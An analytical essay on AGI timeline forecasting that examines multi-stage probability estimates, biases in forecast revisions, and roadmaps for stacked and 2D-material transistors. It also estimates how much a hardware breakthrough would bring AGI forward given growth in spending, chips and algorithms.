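Some forecasters estimate the chance of AGI by listing everything that has to happen first and multiplying the probabilities. The best-known example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's milestone was AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stress that this is a demanding standard, which excludes both superhuman AI that is too expensive and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

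They listed ten conditions. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold, and the last column multiplies them as it goes down.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
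| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail development | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail development | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail development | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail development | 95% | 0.40% |

The 16% for cheap operation is the lowest figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that running the equivalent of one person would have cost about $1 million an hour in 2023. That would have to fall by a factor of 40,000 to reach $25. They based this estimate partly on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows well.

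The 16% chance that costs will fall far enough looks low today, at least for desk work, because AI already does some skilled tasks for far less than people cost. But raising this number alone to 50% would lift the final product only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Raising it to 80% would give 2%, and even certainty would give only 2.5%. The length of the list matters more, because even if each of the first five conditions had an 80% chance, the product of all ten would be only 12%.

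The estimate also depends on the milestone. Most definitions of AGI don't require robots or enough chips to run AGI throughout the economy. Without those two conditions, the estimate is 1.4%, or 7% if AGI has an 80% chance of being cheap to run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, for a total of no more than 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the odds on prediction markets were 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to pass the rest.

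*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that each stage's probability in a multi-stage forecast has to assume a world where every earlier stage has already succeeded. People find such worlds hard to imagine. They also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, so adding stages lowers the final estimate whatever the subject.

Another common fault is to treat every stage as necessary when success at one can make up for failure at another. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic of the estimate compared it to adding up five uncertain quantities. There is a 3% chance that all five are above average but a 50% chance that their sum is, because a large surplus in one can cover shortfalls in the others. Much better algorithms, for instance, would reduce the number of chips that AGI needs. The critic also doubted that slow learning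 was an obstacle, since a company can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI and pool what they learn.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps succeeded, so they had not multiplied independent probabilities. Without that assumption, some of their figures would have been far lower. He agreed that copies of an AI can learn in parallel but thought they would still have to wait for real-world results. He noted that self-driving cars had learned more slowly than teenagers despite enormous investment, partly because simulations are imperfect and real mistakes are expensive.

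He also rejected the charge of overconfidence. His individual estimates ran from 16% to 95%, and their product was small because he was unsure about so many steps at once. In his view, someone who gives AGI by 2043 a high chance is more confident, because they have to be nearly sure of every step. In the paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders respond to the complaint that their list leaves out routes to AGI by pointing out that it could just as easily leave out obstacles.

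Their arithmetic is valid, and their defense is better than the word "fallacy" suggests. But their list includes five kinds of event that could derail AGI and none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments with unlimited budgets. If there were a 10% chance that such an event would bring AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 10%. When the main estimate is so small, leaving out even unlikely routes to AGI can make the total many times too low.

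Multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps can explain why a particular estimate is low, but it probably isn't the main reason panels' forecasts have been too slow, because panels mostly forecast scores and dates directly.

### Breakthroughs nobody foresaw

The argument from unforeseen breakthroughs needs three premises:

1. Researchers will make important breakthroughs that nobody can name today.
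2. Forecasters leave these out of their dates, or give them too little weight.
3. Unforeseen breakthroughs will bring AGI forward by more than unforeseen obstacles delay it.

If all three are true, AGI will probably arrive before the median dates. Few people would dispute that there will be breakthroughs, so the argument depends on whether forecasters have already allowed for them and whether obstacles will cancel them out.

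Forecasters who build a date from a list of known technologies can easily leave out unknown ones, much as the energy modelers did when they set a minimum price for solar power. But trends in AI, like trends in technology costs, already include breakthroughs at their usual rate. METR's time horizons grew partly because developers invented reasoning models, which few people had planned for in 2019. Someone who extends that trend and then adds years of extra progress for future breakthroughs counts them twice.

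AI that does research could make breakthroughs more frequent than the trend implies. But forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues already model this, so it is a poor example of something nobody foresaw.

Obstacles can be just as hard to foresee. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's last five conditions together imply a 62% chance that regulation, war or some other disruption would derail AGI otherwise on course for 2043. That figure may be too high, but the chance is clearly above zero, and many AGI forecasts leave out at least one of these obstacles. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, yet in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause, which would make AGI arrive later than they forecast.

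Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics, the economy and culture increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that the people who forecast AI's abilities well have a worse record on these subjects. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story of the years to 2026, whose technical predictions mostly held up but whose political and cultural ones mostly did not. This is a good reason to be less certain about AGI dates, but it doesn't show whether the dates are too early or too late, since governments could slow AI down or speed it up.

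An obstacle may shift a median more than an equally likely breakthrough does. In the invented forecast used earlier, AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2040. Suppose the forecaster had overlooked a 30% chance of a breakthrough that would certainly bring AGI by the end of 2029. The chance by that date becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%, so the median moves about three years earlier.

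Suppose the author had instead overlooked a 30% chance of a war or treaty that would hold AGI back beyond 2040. The overall chance then reaches 50% only when the original forecast reaches 71% (0.5 ÷ 0.7), which happens late in 2039, so the median moves seven years later. The effects differ because a breakthrough can't bring AGI forward past today, while an obstacle can delay it for decades.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Unforeseen breakthroughs are a reason to expect faster progress than forecasts based only on known technologies predict. They are also a reason to give very early dates some probability, just as unforeseen obstacles are for very late dates. Together they widen the range of the forecast, but they don't justify an earlier median unless someone can show that the breakthroughs will outweigh the obstacles.

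### Whether a forecaster's next revision should be predictable

Another way to look for bias is to see whether forecasters keep revising in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 and is sure that next year's evidence will raise this to 60%. She should say 60% now, because she already believes the evidence will support it. If she thinks there is an even chance of rising to 60%, she must also think there is an even chance of falling to 40%. In symbols, if A is AGI by 2035 and E is some evidence that may appear next year,

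P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)

A forecaster's probability today should be the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders appeal to the same rule, that a forecaster should not expect new information to move a belief in a particular direction. So if outsiders can reliably predict which way a forecaster will revise, she is ignoring something.

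The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, and median dates can break it even when the forecaster has made no mistake. In the invented forecast, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, the forecaster has to rule out those years and spread their probability over the later ones. The median then moves from the end of 2032 to early 2036, even if nothing else has changed. A sound forecaster's median will therefore tend to move later until AGI arrives. When medians move earlier, there must have been news of faster progress than the forecaster expected.

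Published forecasts have shifted substantially, both earlier and later. The median for Metaculus's stronger question moved much earlier in 2022 and 2023, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. AI Impacts' surveys contain only one big revision to the date for HLMI, in 2023, and one revision isn't enough to show that its direction was predictable.

The AI Futures Project has revised more often. Eli Lifland's median for AI that beats top experts moved later twice in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. Three of the four revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before. That could mean that he reacts to evidence too gradually, but four coin flips would produce at least three heads 31% of the time. Anyone relying on the pattern in November 2025 would have expected his dates to keep getting later, but the next revision moved them earlier.

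The revisions suggest that forecasters' AGI dates were far too late before 2023, but they don't support a rule that the dates should always move earlier. Most forecasters have since corrected for the error, which is a reason not to correct their dates for it again.

### What happens if the dates are corrected anyway

The simplest correction is to multiply the expected wait for AGI by the ratio of actual to expected wait in a past forecast. In 2022 the median superforecaster in the XPT expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in about 13 years, and the median expert expected it in about 8, but it took 3. In 2026 LEAP's experts said AGI was 24 years away if it arrives before 2100, a condition this calculation ignores. Multiplying 24 years by 3/13 gives 5.5 years, or 2031, and multiplying by 3/8 gives 9 years, or 2035.

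Other past forecasts are just as easy to use, and the table applies the same method to six of them.

| Past forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | LEAP's 24 years become | AGI in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 29 years | Under 2 years | 1.5 years | 2027 |
| XPT superforecasters: Olympiad gold | 13 years | 3 years | 5.5 years | 2031 |
| XPT experts: Olympiad gold | 8 years | 3 years | 9 years | 2035 |
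| AI Digest respondents: benchmark scores | 1 year | About 1 year | 24 years | 2050 |
| *AI 2027*, at the 65% pace found by Lifland and Kokotajlo | 13 months | 20 months | 37 years | 2063 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer as world chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 94 years | 2120 |

The answer therefore depends on which case is chosen, and most choices could be criticized as picked for their result. The mathematics forecasts concern one field where AI has done unusually well, while LEAP's definition covers every desk job, including those where AI improves most slowly. Simon and Newell's predictions would push the date later, but they had no system that played chess well. The predictions collected by AI Forecast Ledger would also push it later, but they are prominent public claims, not panel forecasts.

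The XPT is probably the closest match, but only because LEAP also surveys experts and superforecasters. No panel has a track record on forecasts 24 years ahead, and errors may not grow in proportion to the length of the forecast. The XPT's superforecasters were 10 years too late about the Olympiad, and its experts 5 years. Subtracting those errors from 2050, instead of multiplying by the ratios, gives 2040 and 2045. The data don't favor either method.

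A better correction would start from a cause of the error. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. By spring 2026, METR had measured a horizon of 3.1 hours, which is 1.4 doublings short of eight. Even at the old, slower pace of doubling, AI would reach eight hours by early 2027, so the experts' date for this milestone looks about three years too late. If they are right about how long the remaining steps will take, their date for AGI should move from 2050 to 2047.

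The experts may also have misjudged the pace of later progress. If the remaining 20 years depended entirely on how fast time horizons grow, and the experts had assumed a doubling every seven months when the right figure was four, the wait would shrink to about 11 years and AGI would arrive around 2038. That is close to the largest shift this error could justify. Much of the wait probably depends on other things, such as learning from slow feedback and gaining experience in particular jobs, which the growth of time horizons does little to measure.

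The same correction does not change the forecasts of AGI between 2027 and 2030, because most of the forecasters already assume the faster pace, and several expect it to increase.

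## Transistors a few atoms thick: what has been built and when they could be mass-produced

One breakthrough that forecasters might miss, according to the popular argument, is a chip with stacked layers of transistors a few atoms thick. Researchers have already built such transistors. In June 2026 they packed them almost as closely as the best silicon ones, on a wafer of the size leading factories use. But published industry plans put them in fast processors no earlier than 2034, and perhaps not until the 2040s.

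### How a transistor switches, and why short ones leak

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current enters at one end, called the source, flows through a channel of semiconductor and leaves at the other end, called the drain. The gate sits beside the channel, behind a thin layer of insulator. The voltage on the gate creates an electric field that lets current through the channel or blocks it. A good transistor carries a large current when on, leaks very little when off and switches quickly between the two (alwaysbecurious, 2026, *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*).

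Ordinary logic circuits combine two types of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when the gate voltage is high, and a p-type conducts when it is low. Designers connect them so that one blocks the current whenever the other conducts, which means the circuit uses little power except when it switches.

Shorter channels let more transistors fit on a chip, but they bring the source and drain closer together. Their electric fields then reach into the channel and weaken the gate's control, so some current leaks even when the transistor is off, mostly along the parts of the channel farthest from the gate. Across billions of transistors, these small leaks waste a lot of power.

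Engineers have responded by putting the gate on more sides of the channel. In the chips of the 2010s it covered three sides, and in the newest ones it surrounds the channel completely. They can also make the channel thinner, so that no part of it is far from the gate. In a standard approximation, the shortest channel that still switches off properly follows

shortest length ∝ √(channel thickness × insulator thickness)

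If nothing else changed, replacing a silicon sheet 5 nanometers (nm) thick with a sheet 0.7 nm thick would allow a channel about 2.7 times shorter.

Silicon a few atoms thick doesn't work well in a transistor. Charge moves through it much less easily than through thicker silicon, so the transistor carries too little current when on. imec, a Belgian research center that develops chip technology with the major manufacturers, expects this to become a serious problem once channels are shorter than 10 nm.

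A 2D material is a semiconductor that naturally forms sheets about three atoms thick. The best known, molybdenum disulfide, has a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulfur and is about 0.7 nm thick. Unlike atoms at a cut silicon surface, atoms in a 2D sheet have almost no unused bonds, and charge can still move through the sheet fairly easily.

### Three kinds of stacking

News reports often run together three technologies that all build chips upward.

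Companies already use **stacked chips**, made by piling up finished chips or large blocks of circuitry and connecting them vertically. 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) describes a phone processor in which Huawei stacks logic circuits, raising the density by 53.5% to 238 million transistors per square millimeter. The transistors themselves are ordinary.

**Stacked silicon transistors**, usually called CFETs (complementary field-effect transistors), place the n-type and p-type transistors of a logic circuit one above the other instead of side by side. Intel's experiments suggest that CFETs could make logic circuits 30–50% smaller. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has shown a test circuit with about a thousand of them. IBM presented its own design, the nanostack, in June 2026. IBM and Siemens are now working to bring it closer to manufacturing (Hsiao, 2026, *IBM and Siemens collaborate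 to advance nanostack chip architecture*).

The popular example is **stacked 2D transistors**, in which engineers add layers of transistors with channels about three atoms thick on top of a circuit. Chipmakers, however, have mainly wanted 2D materials for shorter channels rather than for extra layers. Imec's long-range plan would eventually combine the two aims, ending with CFETs that have 2D channels.

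### Growing a crystal without ruining the chip below

The transistors on a normal chip sit at the surface of a silicon wafer, which is one nearly perfect crystal, and the metal wiring goes above them. Another layer of transistors on top needs its own good crystal, because charge slows at the boundaries between misaligned grains. Direct growth of 2D materials normally requires about 1,000 °C, according to imec, but finished silicon circuits start to degrade above about 400 °C.

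One solution is to grow the sheet on a more suitable surface, such as sapphire, and then move it onto the chip at around 300 °C. This adds manufacturing steps, and a wafer-sized sheet three atoms thick is hard to move without tearing it or leaving dirt behind. The alternative is to find a way to grow the sheet at a lower temperature.

In April 2023, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew molybdenum disulfide directly on a finished silicon wafer 200 mm across. The popular example probably comes from MIT News' *MIT engineers “grow” atomically thin transistors on top of computer chips*, because it compares stacked 2D transistors to the floors of a building.

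Molybdenum disulfide is made from two gases that must break down before they can react, which had required more than 550 °C. The team built a furnace with two zones and placed the wafer in the cooler one, below 400 °C, which was hot enough to break down the molybdenum gas. The sulfur gas broke down in the hotter zone and then flowed back to the wafer. A thin coating protected the chip's metal from the sulfur. The furnace produced an even layer in under an hour, compared with a day or more for earlier methods. The team planned to grow many layers of transistors but had not yet done so.

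Another MIT group, led by Jeehwan Kim, worked on crystal quality. It had previously grown single crystals of 2D materials in tiny pockets on a wafer, but only at about 900 °C. In December 2024, the group reported doing it at 380 °C (MIT News, *MIT engineers grow “high-rise” 3D chips*). It started each crystal at the edge of its pocket, which took less heat than starting it in the middle. The idea came from metal casting, where crystals form most easily at the edges of a mold.

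Kim's group then grew molybdenum disulfide, which suits n-type transistors, and tungsten diselenide, which suits p-type ones, directly on top of each other. Kim thinks the method could stack tens or even hundreds of layers and has founded a company to develop it. At that point the group had made only small arrays of devices.

### From single devices to factory wafers

In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Nature* that they had built a 32-bit processor from about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. This showed that 2D transistors can work together as a computer. But Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip introduced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, about 35 million times as many. At the density of Huawei's phone processor, 5,900 transistors would fit in a square 0.005 millimeters wide.

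Industrial researchers have concentrated on making 2D transistors with existing factory equipment, which handles wafers 300 mm across. imec and Intel made the first p-type 2D transistors on such wafers in 2023. In 2024 imec transferred 2D sheets onto 300 mm wafers, leaving more than 99.5% of the film in good physical condition. The same year it reported working transistors with stacked molybdenum disulfide sheets. These transistors carried over a billion times as much current when on as when off.

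The most important result so far came in June 2026 from imec, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026) reports that the three put n-type and p-type transistors on the same 300 mm wafer, with neighboring gates 50 nm apart. The channels were as short as 28 nm, and 94% of the transistors worked.

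Earlier 2D transistors could not be packed closely because they needed large metal contacts to carry enough current. The three organizations reversed the usual order by making the contacts first. They filled narrow trenches with tungsten, laid the 2D sheet over them, and added the gate on top. This meant they did not have to deposit the contact metal on the delicate sheet.

A spacing of 50 nm is close to the best in production. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives 50 nm for Intel's 18A process and about 48 nm for the current generation on imec's plan. But a 28 nm channel is much longer than the length at which imec expects silicon to become too thick, so the experiment showed that factories can make small 2D transistors but did not show that they outperform silicon.

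Two results announced in August concern the performance of transistors, not of complete processors. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and at Stanford found that transistors with single-layer channels can shrink to very small sizes without performing worse, according to Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026). IT之家's *有助于突破摩尔定律极限，台积电等研发出单层二硫化钼MoS2顶栅极晶体管* (2026) reports that TSMC and a Taiwanese university made a high-performance transistor from a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, with the gate on top.

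### What production still lacks

In January 2025 imec named three obstacles as the most critical: making low-resistance contacts in a factory, controlling doping, and combining n-type and p-type devices. The June 2026 result made progress on the contacts and on combining the two types of device.

Contacts are difficult because an energy barrier forms where metal meets the semiconductor. In silicon, engineers get around the barrier partly by doping, or adding a small number of foreign atoms to change how the material conducts. They usually fire the atoms into the crystal, but this seriously damages a sheet three atoms thick. Researchers are trying gentler methods, such as treating only the surface, but imec saw no clear solution in 2025. Without good doping, it is also hard to set the voltage at which each transistor turns on.

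The p-type devices used to be clearly worse than the n-type ones, but in June the best of them performed almost as well as the record laboratory devices. No single 2D material is best for both types, so a factory has to handle two. The June wafer combined them as separate films, transferred side by side. Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer* notes that nobody can yet transfer films cleanly over whole wafers at the speed a factory needs, and that data on long-term reliability are missing.

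The insulator between gate and channel is also hard to deposit on a 2D sheet. The usual method builds it up one atomic layer at a time and relies on unused bonds at the surface to hold the first layer in place, but a 2D sheet has almost none. In the laboratory, imec and the chipmakers have made good progress on this problem.

With 94% of transistors working, the technology is still far from a commercial chip. At that rate, a processor the size of Fudan's would contain about 350 faulty transistors. On a chip with 208 billion transistors, even one fault per billion would leave about 200. Chip designers can work around faults by including spare circuits and switching off damaged sections, but only when faults are rare.

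Heat would remain a problem even if every transistor worked. Each added layer produces more heat in the same area, and heat escapes less easily from the lower layers. imec already expects heat removal to limit CFETs, which have only two levels of transistors. A chip with dozens of active layers would need much lower power per transistor, better cooling or layers that are mostly idle. Memory is idle more than the arithmetic circuits of an AI chip are.

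### When chipmakers expect to use them

Chipmakers name each generation after a length, such as 2 nm or 0.7 nm, that no longer matches any measurement on the chip. imec's roadmap, updated in May 2026, runs from today's 2 nm generation to the 0.2 nm generation around 2041. The dates for stacked and 2D transistors come from imec and several other sources.

| Technology | Who gave the date | Expected date |
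|---|---|---|
| IBM's nanostack in production | IBM, June 2026 | About 2031, at the earliest |
| Silicon CFETs | imec's roadmap, May 2026 | Around 2033 |
| Silicon CFETs in commercial use | imec's chief executive, November 2026 | 2036 |
| 2D devices for supporting jobs, such as switching power | imec, January 2025 | With the 0.7 nm generation, around 2033 |
| 2D channels | International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast | 2034, at the earliest |
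| 2D channels in CFETs | imec's roadmap, May 2026 | Around 2041 |

The industry date of 2034 and imec's date of 2041 conflict less if they refer to different uses. imec wants to start with simple 2D devices in the wiring layers or on the back of the wafer, where there is more room and performance matters less. These would switch blocks of the chip on and off or regulate their voltage. Tom's Hardware also expects the first 2D devices in production to have a modest role of this kind. 2D materials could therefore be in commercial chips by the mid-2030s but improve AI hardware only slightly.

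imec's 2041 date, which IEEE Spectrum also reported, is for 2D channels in the main logic. Even this may be too early. Mujtaba, in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034*, describes a version of imec's roadmap that puts 2D transistors between 2043 and 2046.

CFETs are closer to production, but their expected date has recently slipped. In May imec presented them as the leading candidate for the 0.7 nm generation in 2033. In November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said they would not be in commercial use until the 0.5 nm generation in 2036. No company has announced a production schedule. LaPedus (2024), in *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs*, warned that technical and cost problems might keep them from ever reaching production. One problem is connecting to the lower transistor from the back of the wafer, which has caused many defects. imec's *CFET technology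 moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes a new process, shown in 2026, that lets more of the lower transistors survive.

The CFET delay doesn't automatically push back 2D channels, because the 0.5 nm generation was already due in 2035 or 2036. CFETs have moved to a later generation, but the generations themselves seem to have kept their dates. However, chipmakers would have less time to learn to stack silicon before they also had to change the material.

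imec's roadmap also shows how gradual the planned gains are. The area of a basic logic cell is roughly proportional to the distance between gates multiplied by the cell's height. These are 48 nm and 132 nm today, and imec expects 39 nm and 50 nm in 2038. The area would therefore shrink by a factor of about 3.2 in twelve years, which means that density doubles about every seven years. Moore's law, the trend that made computing so cheap, had it doubling every 18 to 24 months. The planned slowdown already includes CFETs, so they would help to keep progress going but would not bring back the old pace.

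A stack of many 2D layers could do much better than that, but the tens or hundreds of layers that Kim describes have no production date. In 2041, imec plans only to replace the silicon channels in CFETs with 2D materials.

### Whether the breakthrough is still unforeseen

Researchers have studied these materials for more than a decade, and imec has made test transistors from molybdenum disulfide since the late 2010s. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all have research programs, and the main equipment makers are developing tools for the material. 2D transistors are no longer the kind of unforeseen breakthrough that nuclear fission was for Rutherford, because an AI forecaster in 2026 can look up when chipmakers hope to use them.

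A cheap solution to doping and clean transfer might bring 2D logic forward by years, and AI might help to find one. Factories would still have to test the transistors' reliability, raise the yield and redesign their chips. Forecast dates for AI have mostly moved earlier during 2026, while the date for CFETs has slipped by three years.

A technology that comes into use after a forecaster's median date can't make that median earlier, because it changes only the chances for later years. CFETs, expected in 2033, and 2D channels, expected in 2034 at the earliest, would both come too late to affect the forecasts of AGI between 2027 and 2030, including both Metaculus questions and the AI Futures Project's dates. If 2D logic arrives around 2041, it will also be too late to affect Toby Ord's median of 2038 for world-changing AI or Ege Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation.

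2D logic would also come too late for forecasts of superintelligence around 2030, and even for its delayed arrival in the *AI 2040* scenario. If AGI arrives around 2030, it is more likely to speed up the development of 2D transistors than the other way round.

Only the later forecasts leave enough time for 2D logic, such as the medians of 2047 to 2050 from LEAP's panel and the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The popular date of 2050 for superintelligence also falls after 2041. Even with these dates, 2D logic would have less than a decade to get from the first production chips into enough data centers to matter. For anyone with an earlier median, 2D logic could make a difference only if AGI takes longer than they expect.

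## How far a hardware breakthrough would bring AGI forward

If AI chips suddenly delivered ten times the performance per dollar, AGI would probably arrive about a year sooner, assuming spending kept growing and algorithms kept improving at today's rates. The breakthrough would save several years only if spending had stopped growing and algorithms had nearly stopped improving. Better transistors alone would save less time, because they are only part of what limits an AI system.

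### Chips, spending and algorithms

Developers can increase effective compute in three ways. They can buy chips that do more per dollar, spend more dollars, or find algorithms that get more out of each calculation. The yearly growth rates multiply:

growth in effective compute = growth in chip performance per dollar × growth in spending × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, and that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two growth factors (1.49 × 3.5) gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI has measured since 2020.

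The rate for algorithms is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all of roughly three to four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That figure includes gains from training after pretraining, which older estimates mostly miss. Much of the gain attributed to algorithms probably comes from better training data.

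When rates multiply, each one's share of the total growth is proportional to its logarithm. On these figures, better chips account for only 10–15% of the growth in effective compute. Spending accounts for a third to a half, and algorithms and data account for the rest.

### How much time a tenfold gain would save

Suppose effective compute is E today and grows g-fold a year. If AGI needs an amount A, it arrives after ln(A/E) ÷ ln g years. Now suppose a breakthrough multiplies the computation each dollar buys by G overnight. The wait becomes ln(A/(G × E)) ÷ ln g years, and the difference between the two is

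time saved = ln G ÷ ln g

The formula no longer contains A, so it works even though nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs. But it assumes that enough effective compute would produce AGI, and that the breakthrough comes before AGI.

| Case | Chips | Spending | Algorithms | g | Time saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates, lower estimate for algorithms | 1.49 | 3.5 | 3 | 16 | 10 months |
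| Current rates, higher estimate for algorithms | 1.49 | 3.5 | 10 | 52 | 7 months |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms slow | 1.49 | 1 | 1.34 | 2 | 3.3 years |

Under an older rule of thumb, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so g is 12 and the saving is 11 months. At current growth rates, the saving is small because developers would soon get the same tenfold increase without the breakthrough.

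Effective compute may have started growing faster recently. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. If that reflects faster growth in effective compute, a hardware gain now saves even less time. But gw suspects that OpenAI was only catching up, in which case the older growth rates are still the better guide.

The table probably overstates the benefit of a breakthrough, since new chips replace old ones gradually. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The gain also has to come on top of the usual improvement. At 49% a year, performance per dollar rises tenfold in just under six years anyway, so a new transistor that took six years to deliver a tenfold gain might only keep the trend going.

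Some of the gain might never reach AI developers. If only one company could make a much better chip, it could charge much more for it. Google's v6e chip gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's older H100, partly because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large profit margin.

But a hardware gain could also make algorithms more effective, because some algorithms help more at larger scales of computation. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older type of language model to a transformer, the design behind today's models, gave the same improvement as a 6.3-fold increase in computation for small training runs and a 26-fold increase for runs 30 times larger. If the benefit kept growing at that rate, ten times as much computation would produce a 26-fold gain in effective compute, and the saving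 in the table's top row would rise from 10 months to 14. That is a long extrapolation, because the experiments were many orders of magnitude smaller than the training runs of leading models.

The same effect makes it less likely that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate for long if spending stopped growing. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and concluded that much of the rest depended on developers using more computation. If computation grew more slowly, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and the time saved by a hardware breakthrough would rise from 18 months toward 3.3 years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the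 finding as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

### Whether spending, power and chip supply can keep growing

A common argument is that the current growth in computation can't last much beyond 2030, so AI will either reach AGI by about then or start to improve more slowly. If that is right, a hardware breakthrough would matter more in the 2030s than it would today.

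Spending on computing can't keep growing at its current rate for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it to roughly $2.5 trillion a year, or about 8% of current US GDP.

The large technology companies that build most of the data centers are also running short of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. The companies can borrow the difference or raise it from investors, but only while lenders and investors expect AI to pay off.

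Electricity looked like the tightest limit a few years ago. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined power, chip production, training data and the unavoidable delays inside a training run, and concluded that fourfold yearly growth in training compute could probably continue until 2030. By then, according to the study's estimates as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a training run in one place could draw 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW), and one spread over many places 2 to 45 GW. A gigawatt is about the output of one nuclear reactor. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, and it considered the power harder to obtain than the money or the chips (PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*).

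Builders have kept up so far. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the largest sites are now close to 1 GW. In December 2025, Epoch AI's researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. They had earlier described how a company could train one model across a dozen sites with a combined capacity of 10 GW. OpenAI's Stargate project is due to exceed 9 GW by 2029, though only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

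However, the ten-month doubling will probably end before 2031. If it continued to the end of 2030, a single site would have about 30 GW, which Epoch AI estimates is enough to run all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

Construction times also point to a slowdown. Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives typical times of one to two years, or up to three for sites over a gigawatt. The longer a site takes to build, the earlier a company has to commit the money, before it knows how well its next models will sell. But builders have beaten expectations. In that analysis, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

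Chip supply may slow the AI companies first. Juniewicz and You (2026) report in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's computing power was growing around fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. A company can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. If they started with a quarter and all grew fourfold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years.

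After that they could grow only as fast as the supply. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, g is 7.5, and a tenfold hardware gain saves about 14 months.

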